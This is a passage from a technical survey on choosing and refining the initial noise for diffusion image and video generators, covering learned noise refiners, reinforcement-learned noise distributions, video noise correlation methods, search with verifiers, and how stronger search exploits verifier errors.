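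They also gave the refiner and the generator different prompts. The refiner's prompt was always for a lion, and the generator ran without guidance. Given an empty prompt, the generator still drew a cat-like animal. Given "a photo of a tiger in the wild", it drew a tiger in the lion's layout. Given a prompt for a laptop on a desk, it produced an incoherent picture with no laptop, but turning guidance on produced a proper laptop. The refined noise therefore contains a rough outline of the subject, while the natural trigger patches that Ban and colleagues studied mostly determine where an object appears. This single illustrated example doesn't show how often a mismatch ruins an image.

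The failed laptop suggests that guidance helps with ordinary noise partly because it helps the generator override chance shapes in the noise, which rarely suit the prompt. The failure also shows that a user can't refine noise for one prompt and reuse it for an unrelated one.

*Noise Projection* (2025) trains a similar refiner to improve how well images match their prompts. The refiner is a small network that takes the random noise and the prompt's embedding and returns refined noise in one pass.

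### Training on the reward itself

A refiner can also learn without examples of good noise. If the generator and the reward model are differentiable, a developer can train the refiner directly to raise the score of the finished image. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) did this with one-step generators, for which backpropagation takes little memory. They wanted to replace ReNO's iterative optimization with a single pass through a network.

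Their target is a distribution of images in which high-reward images are more common. If $q(x)$ is the density of an image under the original generator, the target is proportional to $q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$. A frozen generator can produce exactly this distribution if its starting noise follows the same density that *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* aims for:

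$$p^\star(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(z)\,e^{r(G(z))/\lambda}$$

where $p_0$ is the standard Gaussian density and $Z$ makes the total probability 1. The proof is short. All noise arrays that lead to the same image have the same reward, so the formula multiplies their densities by the same factor. The density of the image changes by that factor too, which gives the target.

The refiner adds a correction $f(z)$ to the random noise. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the corrected noise. Its KL divergence from the ideal one is

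$$\mathrm{KL}(p_f\,\|\,p^\star) = \mathrm{KL}(p_f\,\|\,p_0) - \frac1\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[r\big(G(z+f(z))\big)\big] + \log Z$$

Reducing it means raising the reward while keeping the corrected noise close to Gaussian. If $f$ doesn't send two arrays to the same place, the Gaussian term is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_f\,\|\,p_0) = \mathbb E\Big[\tfrac12\lVert f(z)\rVert^2 + z\cdot f(z) - \log\lvert\det(I+J)\rvert\Big]$$

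where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$. The determinant measures how much the refiner stretches or compresses the noise space, and it takes too much computation to evaluate during training. Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables, says that the average of $z\cdot f(z)$ equals the average of $\operatorname{tr} J$, the sum of $J$'s diagonal. For a small $J$, $\log\lvert\det(I+J)\rvert$ is also close to $\operatorname{tr} J$, so these two terms nearly cancel. With $\lambda = 1$, this leaves a simple loss:

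$$L = \mathbb E\Big[\tfrac12\lVert f(z)\rVert^2 - r\big(G(z+f(z))\big)\Big]$$

The exact divergence would limit how far the images can drift, because passing two distributions through the same generator can't increase the KL divergence between them. MIRA's objection doesn't apply to this limit, since it concerns the distance between individual noise arrays. The simplified penalty gives a weaker guarantee because it omits some terms of the divergence. If $f$ changes by at most $\ell$ for each unit of change in $z$, the omitted terms are at most $d\,(-\log(1-\ell)-\ell)$. For $d = 16{,}384$, this bound is 0.8 nats at $\ell = 0.01$ but 88 nats at $\ell = 0.1$, and Eyring and colleagues don't enforce any limit on $\ell$ in training.

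The simplified penalty can also underestimate a loss of variety. If a refiner halved every number in the noise, the penalty would be 0.125 per number, while the true divergence would be 0.32.

The refiner is again the generator with a LoRA, but here the last layer is changed to output only the adapter's contribution. Matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the first corrections are zero and training begins with normal images. Reusing the generator saves memory and starts the refiner from a network that can already use the prompt. Eyring and colleagues found it hard to teach this to a separate network with limited data. The adapter also needs a high enough rank. With SANA-Sprint, ranks of 64 and 128 both raised the GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.75, while rank 16 reached 0.71 and rank 8 had no effect.

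### How much of ReNO's gain a refiner keeps

Eyring and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts with ReNO's combination of four rewards, then tested on GenEval prompts that were not in the training set. These are the scores, with the time per image in brackets:

| Generator | No refinement | Noise Hypernetwork | Best-of-50 | ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.60 (10 s) | 0.63 (20 s) |
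| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.79 (15 s) | 0.81 (30 s) |
| FLUX-schnell, 4 steps | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | – | 0.76 (40 s) |

The refiner kept 57% of ReNO's gain on SD-Turbo, 45% on SANA-Sprint and 50% on FLUX-schnell, and was 44 to 100 times as fast. Very small searches compete more closely with the refiner. On SANA-Sprint, Bucciarelli and colleagues got most of the same gain by choosing the better of two images, although this took about half a second per prompt.

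An extra pass also helped more when it refined the noise than when it added a sampling step. SANA-Sprint scored 0.75 with one step from refined noise and 0.72 with two steps without refinement. The refiner's advantage shrank with longer sampling, from 0.04 at four steps to 0.02 at eight and 0.01 at 32. SANA-Sprint is designed for a few steps, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary diffusion models.

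Variety fell somewhat. Eyring and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 553 prompts and compared their visual features. The average similarity between images for the same prompt rose from 0.780 to 0.825, so the average distance (1 minus the similarity) fell by a fifth, though they describe the variety as about the same as before.

*Retrieving and Refining Winning Noise Tickets for Diffusion-Based Motion Generation* (2026) applies the same design to human movement. It trains a LoRA to match a generated motion to its text description, with a penalty on the size of the correction. The LoRA replaces a slower optimization of the noise.

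### The comparison with direct fine-tuning

The redness test compares a noise refiner with a LoRA that fine-tunes the image generator itself. The reward is the strength of the red channel minus the average of green and blue. Eyring and colleagues trained both on 30 prompts with SANA-Sprint and tested them on four others. As the fine-tuned generator's images became redder, their ImageReward score fell sharply. The refiner made images redder without a significant drop in ImageReward. At the refiner's learning rate, the fine-tuned generator collapsed to plain red images within a few training steps, so Eyring and colleagues used a lower rate for fine-tuning.

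When the comparison was repeated with the four preference rewards, fine-tuning lowered SANA-Sprint's GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.67 with one step and from 0.73 to 0.62 with four steps. The refiner instead raised the score to 0.75 with one step and 0.77 with four.

In both experiments, the refiner has a penalty for drifting, but the fine-tuning it is compared with does not. Eyring and colleagues left it out of the fine-tuning because they know of no practical way to compute the right penalty for a one-step generator. The results therefore show that the refiner is safer than fine-tuning without a penalty, but not whether this is because it changes the noise or because it has the penalty. Other forms of fine-tuning do much better. Flow-GRPO, for example, made a large gain on GenEval, although its reward used the same kind of check as GenEval.

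### Learning a noise distribution by trial and error

Reinforcement learning needs neither good examples nor a differentiable reward. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *FIND*, give every number in the noise its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, starting from 0 and 1. For a single prompt, the program repeatedly draws noise from this distribution, generates an image, scores it with ImageReward and adjusts the distribution. The gradient for a mean is

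$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[r]}{\partial \mu_j} = \mathbb E\left[(r-\bar r)\,\frac{z_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j^2}\right]$$

When an image scores above the expected reward $\bar r$, the means move towards the noise that produced it, and when it scores below, they move away. A small network learns to predict $\bar r$ during training. To keep the updates small, FIND ignores any update that would change the probability of the sampled noise by more than 2%.

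With Stable Diffusion 1.5, FIND raised the average ImageReward for "a green dog is running on the grass" from −1.64 to 1.45, and for "a dog on the moon" from −1.34 to 1.21. DPOK, a reinforcement learning method that fine-tunes the generator, reached 0.75 and 0.74. FIND was trained to maximize ImageReward, but 33 volunteers who judged eight images from each model also thought FIND's fit the prompts better, rating them 4.70 out of 5, compared with 4.15 for DPOK and 1.58 for the original model. On a larger set of DrawBench prompts, FIND and DPOK scored almost the same, at 0.39 and 0.38, compared with 0.13 for the original model.

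A small shift in the noise was evidently enough, since 150 updates at a learning rate of 0.001 can move each mean by only about 0.15. But if thousands of neighbouring numbers move together, the noise's average can shift far more than it would by chance, and that average strongly affects the output of older models. This may have made unusual colours easier to produce.

FIND must be trained separately for each prompt, but the training can then be used for many images of that prompt. It takes 13.8 minutes on a consumer graphics card, enough time to generate about 150 ordinary images. This makes little sense for a single picture, since one could instead pick the best of those 150. It makes more sense for someone who wants dozens of different images from the same prompt, such as a green dog.

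Miao, Poupart and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, remove this limitation with Noise PPO. A network of 187 million parameters takes the prompt as input and outputs the means and variances of the noise distribution, so one training run covers all prompts. Training took about 20 hours on an A100 with 10,000 prompts, roughly the time FIND would need for 87 prompts on its slower card. The reward combines the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2, and a KL penalty keeps the distribution close to the standard Gaussian.

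Noise PPO's gains were small. The main generator was LCM, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, run with four steps. On 1,632 prompts, its PickScore rose from 21.89 to 22.00, HPSv2 from 27.54 to 27.70 and the aesthetic score from 5.86 to 5.88. On SDXL-Turbo, PickScore rose from 22.574 to 22.600. This is more than the variation between random seeds, but probably too little for anyone to notice. By comparison, best-of-200 raised SDXL's PickScore by 2.6 in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Noise PPO also scored higher than several methods that fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, but most of that lead comes from LCM, which already had a higher total score than those methods.

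### Does golden noise exist?

Zhou and colleagues call noise that gives unusually good images *golden noise*. The evidence that some arrays are good in themselves, as the term can suggest, is weak. Fixed lists of good seeds, for example, brought only small gains.

Noise PPO tests whether each prompt has its own Gaussian distribution that works better than the standard one. The prompt-specific distributions did work better, but only slightly, and their advantage shrank as the number of steps grew. Miao and colleagues say this is because repeated denoising gradually weakens the influence of the initial noise. That can't be the whole explanation for a deterministic sampler, because the initial noise determines the image however many steps it takes. Consistency models such as LCM usually add fresh noise between steps, which would dilute the influence of the initial noise. Additional steps may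 also repair some of the faults that better initial noise would have prevented.

One version of Noise PPO kept a clear lead in aesthetic score at every step count. Its network started with random output weights instead of zeros, so its noise was not standard Gaussian even before training. On SDXL-Turbo, this version raised the aesthetic score but lowered both PickScore and HPSv2.

Noise PPO's small gains don't set a limit on what better noise can do, because its network doesn't take the random array as input and so makes the same shift to every array for a given prompt. The NoiseRefine researchers tried a small network of this kind, which predicted only a mean and variance from the prompt. Without guidance, its images were blurry and had an FID of 217, compared with 13.7 for a refiner that also took the noise as input. A useful correction evidently depends on the array as well as the prompt.

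### Different noise for different regions

NPNet uses one summary of the whole prompt for the entire image. This is a problem for a prompt such as "a red apple on the left and a blue cup on the right", where each side needs something different. An existing method, RPG, has a language model split such a prompt into parts and assign each one to a region. Li combined RPG with NPNet and tested the combination on 220 prompts. The average CLIP similarity rose by only 0.6%, and 38% of the images scored worse than with RPG alone.

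Golden RPG keeps NPNet frozen and adds about 2 million trainable parameters. An attention layer inside NPNet lets each region draw on its own part of the prompt. A second module rescales and shifts the noise in each region:

$$z'_{c,x,y} = \gamma_{k,c}\,z_{c,x,y} + \beta_{k,c}$$

Here $k$ is the region that contains cell $(x,y)$ and $c$ is the channel. A third module estimates how much the prompt would benefit from this and sets the strength accordingly. For each training prompt, Li generated images from five noise arrays. The target was the array whose image regions best matched their descriptions.

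The shift can take the noise far out of distribution. In SDXL's latent, half the image contains 8,192 cells per channel, and the average of that many random numbers typically varies by only 0.011. A shift of 0.1 is nine times as large, and the formula allows shifts up to about 1 before the strength setting reduces them.

Golden RPG had the best scores on RPG's own benchmark of 20 prompts, but Li's training set included those prompts, and some of the figures are preliminary. On 200 T2I-CompBench prompts, it made smoother transitions between regions than plain SDXL, but its CLIP similarity was lower in all four categories, and it was no better at putting objects in the right regions. Fifty people preferred Golden RPG to RPG in 67% of comparisons, though the study didn't include SDXL or NPNet.

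### New prompts and new generators

A refiner can fail on prompts unlike those in its training, and it can't detect when it does. NPNet's results on scenes with several regions may be an example. Reward models can also limit what a refiner learns. Eyring and colleagues note that all four of their reward models process only about the first 77 word fragments of a prompt, so training can't teach the refiner to follow the rest. On DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts, SANA-Sprint's score rose only from 77.6 to 79.2 with the refiner. A user can guard against failures by also generating an image from the unrefined noise and using a verifier to pick the better one, but this gives up much of the time saved.

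Changing the sampler seems to matter less than changing the generator. NoiseRefine was trained with 10 DDIM steps, and its noise also gave good pictures of a cat with three other samplers and up to 50 steps. A refiner, like a list of good seeds, is unlikely to work with a generator that has different latents. A LoRA refiner is even more tied to its generator, because the adapter fits only the weights it was trained on.

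### Is this fine-tuning under another name?

Training a network to supply good noise resembles fine-tuning the generator in several ways. NoiseRefine and Noise Hypernetworks both train a LoRA on the generator's own weights. The program switches the adapter on for one pass and off for the rest, much like a model fine-tuned only for its first step. The developer chooses the reward before training, and a different reward requires a new adapter. Noise Hypernetworks targets the same distribution of images as preference fine-tuning with a KL penalty. A refiner can therefore also learn to exploit a reward model's errors.

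The main difference from fine-tuning is that the frozen generator still makes every image. A refiner can make a rare success common, but it can't make the generator produce an arrangement that no reasonable noise leads to. On the position prompts that only fine-tuning solved in Zhang and Liu's study, a refiner would have had few or no successes to make more common.

Training may also be easier when only the noise changes. The NoiseRefine researchers trained the same kind of LoRA on the denoising network, with the same data and number of steps. It learned more slowly than the refiner, and the loss often exploded. They suggest that the refiner has less to learn because it only has to supply a faint layout, which the generator can already turn into a complete picture.

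## Choosing noise for video generation

Initial noise for a video has a time axis as well as height and width. AnimateDiff, a 2023 model that adds motion layers to Stable Diffusion, makes 16 frames of 512 × 512 pixels from 16 noise arrays containing 262,144 numbers in total. The frames also have to look consistent, and unrelated noise in each frame can make a subject's appearance drift or flicker.

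Each video candidate takes far longer to generate than an image. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Model Already Knows the Best Noise*, measured 248 seconds per video for CogVideoX-2B and 667 seconds for CogVideoX-5B on an H100 graphics card. At that rate, best-of-30 with the larger model would take more than five and a half hours. The verifier also has to judge motion, since scoring frames one at a time can't detect a video that plays backwards.

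### How VBench scores a video

Most of the studies use VBench, a benchmark that rates videos on 16 aspects. It combines them into a quality score and a semantic score (fit to the prompt), each from 0 to 100. The total is four fifths quality and one fifth semantics. Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search*, describe how several of its measures work:

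| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Similarity of each frame's visual features to those of the first frame and the previous frame |
| Motion smoothness | Remove every other frame, have a network fill the gaps, and compare the result with the removed frames |
| Dynamic degree | Amount of movement between consecutive frames |
| Aesthetic quality | Average score of the frames from the LAION aesthetic predictor |
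| Imaging quality | Absence of blur, noise and overexposure in each frame |

A still picture repeated for the whole clip would get a perfect score for subject consistency, because all its frames have the same features, and a nearly perfect score for motion smoothness, because the missing frames are trivial to fill in. Of these five measures, only dynamic degree penalizes such a clip. A newer version, VBench-2.0, tests harder things, such as physics, human anatomy and impossible combinations of objects.

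### Noise shared between frames

In *Preserve Your Own Correlation*, Ge, Nah and colleagues (2023) ran an image generator backwards on video frames to find the noise that would produce each one. Noise arrays from the same video had an average cosine similarity of 0.206, compared with 0.001 for different videos. Sampling independent noise for every frame therefore loses a relationship that the image model has already learned.

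Their method, PYoCo, turns an image generator into a video generator by training it on correlated noise. In the *mixed* version, all frames share one array $z$, and each frame adds an array $z_i$ of its own:

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\alpha\,z + z_i}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

In the *progressive* version, each frame's noise is a modified copy of the previous frame's:

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon_{i-1} + z_i}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

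Each frame's noise is still standard Gaussian on its own. With $\alpha = 0$ the noise is independent across frames, and as $\alpha$ grows it gets closer to identical in every frame, which gives a frozen video. With $\alpha = 2$, the noise in any two frames has a correlation of 0.80 in the mixed version. In the progressive version, the correlation is 0.89 for neighbouring frames and 0.19 for frames 15 apart.

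*Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (2026) explains the benefit using the difference between two noisy frames, in which the shared noise cancels and the real change between the frames remains. In the mixed version, the variance of the remaining noise falls by a factor of $1+\alpha^2$, so with $\alpha = 2$ the network receives the motion with a fifth of the usual noise variance.

PYoCo can't improve a finished generator without further training, because a model trained on independent noise wasn't trained on frames whose noise is so alike. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 22.5 million captioned videos and 1.2 billion captioned images.

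Frames can also be related by moving the noise along with the objects in the video. Ordinary warping would blur the noise by averaging neighbouring values. *How I Warped Your Noise* (2025) avoids this by treating each noise value as the sum of many finer random numbers inside its cell. When motion stretches or shifts a cell, the method adds up the $k$ fine numbers the cell now covers and divides by $\sqrt k$. This keeps the variance at 1 and cells that don't overlap independent.

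This method takes more computation than PYoCo's formulas and requires the motion to be known in advance, for example from an existing video being restyled. Its benefit also depends on how much the editing procedure lets the noise affect the result. The paper reports that the method can make almost no difference when the procedure is tightly constrained, and leaves latent diffusion models to future work.

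### FreeInit

*FreeInit* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2023) improves the noise without any training. It addresses the same leak that gives older image models trouble with very dark and bright pictures. Even at the noisiest training step, a trace of the training video remains, and at the lowest frequencies in space and time it is stronger than the noise. The network is therefore trained on noisy inputs that are already related from frame to frame, but at generation time it receives independent noise for each frame.

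FreeInit adds the missing relationship in four steps:

1. Draw independent noise $\varepsilon$ for all frames and generate a complete video latent $x_0$ with DDIM.
2. Add the same noise back at full strength: $x_T = \sqrt{a_T}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_T}\,\varepsilon$.
3. Apply a Fourier transform over height, width and time. Keep the low frequencies of $x_T$ and replace the high ones with those of a new random array.
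4. Transform back, generate a new video from the result, and repeat from step 2 if desired.

The low frequencies carry the layout and slow changes of the first video, while the new high frequencies may improve the details. Step 3 uses a gradual filter, and at frequencies where it adds half of the old value to half of the new one, the noise has only half its normal power. This may contribute to the overly smooth frames that Wu and colleagues sometimes saw. A sharp cutoff would keep the full power, but it improved consistency much less.

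These results are for three generators from 2023 with four extra rounds. Frame consistency is the average similarity of later frames to the first:

| Generator | Frame consistency | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 85.2 → 92.0 | 97.0 → 75.3 |
| ModelScope | 88.2 → 91.1 | 80.5 → 68.6 |
| VideoCrafter | 85.6 → 89.3 | 92.6 → 83.3 |

FreeInit reduced motion in all three models. Wu and colleagues argue that this made the videos more realistic, since real videos of the same actions have a dynamic degree of 76.8. That holds for AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter, whose excess movement was partly flicker, but ModelScope ended up further from the real value than it began. The filter setting also has a large effect on motion. Doubling the cutoff frequency for AnimateDiff raised consistency slightly, to 93.9, but cut dynamic degree sharply, to 39.1. FreeInit can also remove small, fast objects.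 In one example, it steadied a rose in the wind but removed almost all the water drops around it.

In a study with 42 people and 72 prompts, participants preferred the FreeInit videos in 82% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the generator. Four extra rounds take as much compute as generating five ordinary videos, but the study did not compare FreeInit with the best of five. Most of the gain came from the first extra round. Wu and colleagues recommend two or three, with fewer sampling steps in the early ones. One round of FreeInit gave better consistency than an ordinary run with five times the usual number of sampling steps.

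Newer generators such as Wan 2.1 and HunyuanVideo use flow matching, which should avoid this mismatch. *LatSearch* (2026) tested FreeInit and its successor FreqPrior on VBench-2.0 and concluded that feeding temporal features back into the initial noise did not improve quality. Noise improvements that help image models may not carry over to video either. *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?* (Jing, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic noise initialization, which had helped image models, with ordinary noise on 100 VBench prompts, using a generator similar to VideoCrafter. It found a slight temporal improvement that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.17) and no change in the overall score.

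### Choosing a seed by the model's uncertainty

ANSE, the method of Kim and Kim, picks one of ten seeds without generating any trial videos:

1. Run one denoising step from each seed and take attention maps from some of the network's layers.
2. Make ten copies of each map, blank out random entries in each copy, and rescale the rest.
3. Measure how much the copies disagree.
4. Generate the video from the seed with the least disagreement.

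If $A_1,\dots,A_K$ are the copies and $H$ is the entropy, which is high when attention is spread out, the score is

$$H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k A_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_k H(A_k)$$

For example, suppose one copy splits its attention 0.9 to 0.1 between two regions and another splits it 0.1 to 0.9. Each has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, so the score is 0.37. Two identical copies score 0, even if both spread their attention evenly. The score therefore measures how stable the attention is. Kim and Kim acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture meaning or beauty.

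ANSE raised the VBench total from 77.98 to 79.33 for AnimateDiff, from 81.03 to 81.66 for CogVideoX-2B and from 81.52 to 81.71 for CogVideoX-5B. It lengthened generation by only 9% to 13%. With CogVideoX-2B, the quality score was 82.56 for the seed with the least disagreement, 82.08 for a random seed and 81.93 for the seed with the most disagreement. Dynamic degree also rose, from 0.638 to 0.651, so the gain did not come from suppressing motion. On the larger Wan 2.1 14B, dynamic degree rose from 0.592 to 0.628, while most other measures changed by less than 0.003.

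A good seed for one prompt was not necessarily good for another. Kim and Kim reused a seed that had scored poorly for one prompt, and it improved consistency on a second prompt but reduced it on a third.

### Best-of-n and a tree over frames

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Video-T1*, tested best-of-n, which they call random linear search, with up to 30 videos per prompt. Their verifiers were VisionReward, which answers 29 weighted questions about a video, VideoScore, which learned from human ratings, and the general video-language model VideoLLaMA3. The strongest results came from combining the rankings of all three. These are VBench totals:

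| Generator | One video | With search |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSora 1.2 | 79.76 | 81.65 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 80.91 | 83.89 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 81.61 | 84.42 |
| NOVA | 78.56 | 79.80 |
| Pyramid-Flow (SD3) | 81.72 | 85.31 |
| Pyramid-Flow (FLUX) | 81.61 | 86.51 |

For CogVideoX-5B, the gain is about 15 times as large as ANSE's, but it requires generating up to 30 full videos, while ANSE needs only about an eighth of the computation for one. Most of the gain came from better agreement with the prompt. The score for prompts with several objects rose from 62.1 to 84.5, while Liu and colleagues saw much less improvement in smoothness and flicker across the models. Some failures persisted at every budget. For example, Pyramid-Flow never produced reasonable hand movements for the prompt "A person is clapping".

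NOVA and Pyramid-Flow are *autoregressive*: they generate a video piece by piece in order, and each new frame builds on the earlier ones. This allows a second method, Tree-of-Frames, to drop a video after seeing only its beginning:

1. A language model splits the prompt into an opening scene, an action and an ending.
2. The generator starts several first frames from different noise, and the verifiers reject those that don't fit the opening scene.
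3. The generator extends the surviving videos, sometimes in two different ways, and the verifiers drop the weaker ones according to how well they show the action.
4. The verifiers judge the finished videos against the ending and the whole prompt.

Suppose the search starts with eight candidates for a 20-frame video and halves their number after each frame until one is left. It generates 8 + 4 + 2 + 17 = 31 frames instead of the 160 that best-of-8 requires. In practice, Tree-of-Frames reached scores similar to best-of-n with 31% to 35% of the compute. But a good first frame may lead to poor motion, which nobody can judge from one frame. This method also doesn't work with models such as CogVideoX, which denoise all the frames together.

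*Stream-T1* (2026) applies the idea to newer streaming generators, which produce a video in chunks with a few denoising steps each. Having so few steps keeps the search tree shallow, which leaves enough compute to try many branches at each point.

### Evolutionary search

He and colleagues applied EvoSearch to Wan 2.1 1.3B and HunyuanVideo 13B, generating 33-frame videos. EvoSearch keeps a population of noise arrays and makes small changes to the best ones. The verifier, VideoReward, scores visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. EvoSearch beat best-of-n on that score by 32.8% with Wan and 23.6% with HunyuanVideo, although percentages mean little on a scale that can go below zero.

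Scores that did not guide the search are more informative. These come from 625 prompts in VBench and VBench-2.0, and the last column is the average of six categories:

| Generator and search | Composition | Physics | Long prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 38.1 | 64.4 | 16.8 | 46.6 |
| with best-of-n | 44.7 | 56.1 | 13.7 | 47.0 |
| with EvoSearch | 51.6 | 57.5 | 15.5 | 48.7 |
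| HunyuanVideo | 47.9 | 56.1 | 16.1 | 47.6 |
| with best-of-n | 50.5 | 47.6 | 12.8 | 45.9 |
| with EvoSearch | 51.4 | 61.5 | 14.9 | 49.5 |

Best-of-n made HunyuanVideo worse on average, and every search lowered the score for long prompts. VideoReward evidently gives too little weight to some of what VBench tests. The physics figures appear to come from about 40 videos each (57.5%, for example, is 23 of 40), so chance alone can shift them by about eight points.

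Professional annotators also compared the videos for 200 prompts and preferred EvoSearch to the other search methods, both overall and for visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. With five times the usual compute, Wan 1.3B took as long as a single run of the 14-billion-parameter version and scored higher on VideoReward, the score that the search maximized (−0.15 compared with −1.24).

### Latent beam search

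Oshima and colleagues search during sampling, using a stochastic sampler:

1. Start with $B$ random noise arrays, called beams.
2. Take one denoising step from each beam and add $K$ different noise arrays to the result, which gives $KB$ candidates.
3. Predict the finished video from each candidate and score it.
4. Keep the best $B$ candidates and return to step 2 until no noise is left.

One-pass predictions are unreliable early on, so a *lookahead* version runs six quick deterministic steps before scoring. Lookahead with 8 candidates did about as well as the basic method with 32, and using more than six steps did not improve the results further.

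The verifier is a weighted sum of six measures from VBench. To find the weights, Oshima and colleagues generated 64 videos per prompt, had Gemini 1.5 or GPT-4o grade them from 1 to 10, and tried combinations of weights until the sum matched the grades as closely as possible. These are the verifier's scores with Gemini's weights on full-length clips:

| Method | CogVideoX-5B | Function evaluations | Wan 2.1 1.3B | Function evaluations |
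|---|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 0.429 | 50 | 0.313 | 50 |
| Best-of-128 | 0.478 | 6,400 | 0.357 | 6,400 |
| Beam search, 32 candidates | 0.490 | 2,400 | 0.371 | 2,400 |
| Lookahead, 8 candidates | 0.497 | 2,500 | 0.373 | 2,500 |

The evaluation counts leave out decoding and scoring, which take much of the running time. Lookahead with 8 candidates scores about 400 predicted videos over 50 steps, while best-of-128 scores only 128. Oshima and colleagues still found that beam search outperformed best-of-n at equal running time. Three human raters also preferred the lookahead videos to the best-of-64 videos for Latte, CogVideoX and Wan 2.1 14B.

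Gradient methods are much harder to use for video because they must backpropagate through the decoder for many frames. With Latte, a 1.1-billion-parameter generator, beam search with lookahead needed 39 GB of memory, and a gradient-based search ran out of memory on a 48 GB card. *NoisEasier* (2026) nevertheless applies noise optimization to text-to-video generation.

Apart from Stream-T1, the results on search above come from generators released by early 2025. Work in 2026 concentrates on reducing the computation that search requires. LatSearch guides its search with a reward computed from the latent, and the overview in *Test-Time Scaling for Video Diffusion Models via Diagnosis-Guided Candidate Recycling* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the search budget to the prompt's complexity.

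### When verifiers remove the motion

Oshima and colleagues tested searches that rely on a single measure. When they picked the best of 64 videos by subject consistency, motion smoothness, aesthetic quality or imaging quality, the selected videos tended to have little movement. Selecting by dynamic degree produced more movement, but subjects often changed from frame to frame. Dynamic degree was negatively correlated with many of the other measures.

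How much weight motion should get depends on the prompt. Gemini's grades implied a large weight for scenes such as a stampede or a collapsing bookshelf, and a small one for "cat looks at the camera". A fixed set of weights will therefore favour too little motion for some prompts or too much for others.

Search can reduce motion slightly even with a balanced verifier. On 30 everyday prompts, beam search with weights fitted to those prompts raised Latte's average VideoScore from 2.40 to 2.53 but lowered its motion rating from 2.91 to 2.88. With weights fitted to high-motion prompts, the motion rating was 2.90, but the average rose only to 2.42.

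Using a vision-language model as the standard introduces its own errors. On a separate set of videos with human ratings, Gemini's grades correlated with people's at 0.49 and GPT-4o's at 0.51. In one case, people rated a video of a girl with missing arms 1.2 out of 5, but Gemini gave it 8 out of 10.

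## How stronger search exploits weaknesses in the verifier

Tang and colleagues distinguish two ways a verifier's score can rise without the image improving. In the first, the verifier overrates a kind of image that the generator already makes, and the search returns more of that kind. In the second, the search moves outside the range of images the generator learned to make, and the image degrades.

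Tang and colleagues illustrate the second case with a small diffusion model trained to produce points on a ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 units from the centre. They rewarded closeness to (1.4, 1.4), well outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps on the noise, every point had left the ring. Best-of-n would have returned points on the outer edge, near (0.85, 0.85), because it can only choose among points that the model generates from ordinary noise.

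### How selection overstates quality

Under the best-of-n formula, if score and quality have a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 images is 2.51 standard deviations above average in score but only 1.25 in quality. The correlation is 0.5, for example, when the score is true quality, with a variance of 1, plus an independent error with a variance of 3, and both are normally distributed. Error then accounts for three quarters of both the variance in scores and the top image's lead over the average score.

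In this model, more search always helps, although the score increasingly overstates how much.

Real verifiers can do worse because their errors need not be normal. Few of the pictures in a reward model's training data resemble the rare images at the top of a very large search. Suppose that one image in 1,000 has a defect that puts its score six standard deviations above average, although people would rate it two below. If the other images follow the normal model, the results are:

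| Candidates | Chance that a defective image wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.67 |

With 1,000 candidates, the user gets a worse picture on average than with no search at all.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated best-of-$n$ with several kinds of error and up to 65,536 candidates. With normally distributed errors, the true value of the winner rose steadily with $n$. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose extreme values are so frequent that its variance is infinite, the winner was never significantly better than an average candidate.

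*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the probability of a reward beyond $x$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$, up to scaling, the reward under best-of-n grows no faster than about $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. The paper concludes that best-of-n then avoids the severe failures that can occur in fine-tuning with a KL penalty. But the bound applies to the reward used in the search, not to true quality, which still falls in the example with defective images even though that example satisfies the condition.

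Experiments outside image generation have found such a rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a language model generated $n$ answers to each problem in GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and a reward model picked one. Accuracy first rose with $n$ and then declined. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested networks that control robots. With a perfect verifier, more candidates meant more tasks completed safely. When the researchers added controlled errors to the verifier, more candidates widened the gap between predicted and true reward, which could cancel the gains and increase safety violations.

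### Better images but less variety

Ma and colleagues introduced the term *verifier hacking* for an effect they saw on ImageNet. They generated 256 × 256 pixel images of known categories and kept the candidate that a classifier matched most strongly to the right category. The classifier used features from either CLIP or DINO, an image network trained without labels. They measured *precision*, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, which reflects variety.

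As the number of candidates grew, precision and the Inception Score kept rising while recall fell. Beyond a certain amount of search, FID suddenly began to worsen. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the loss of variety, since the individual images were still improving.

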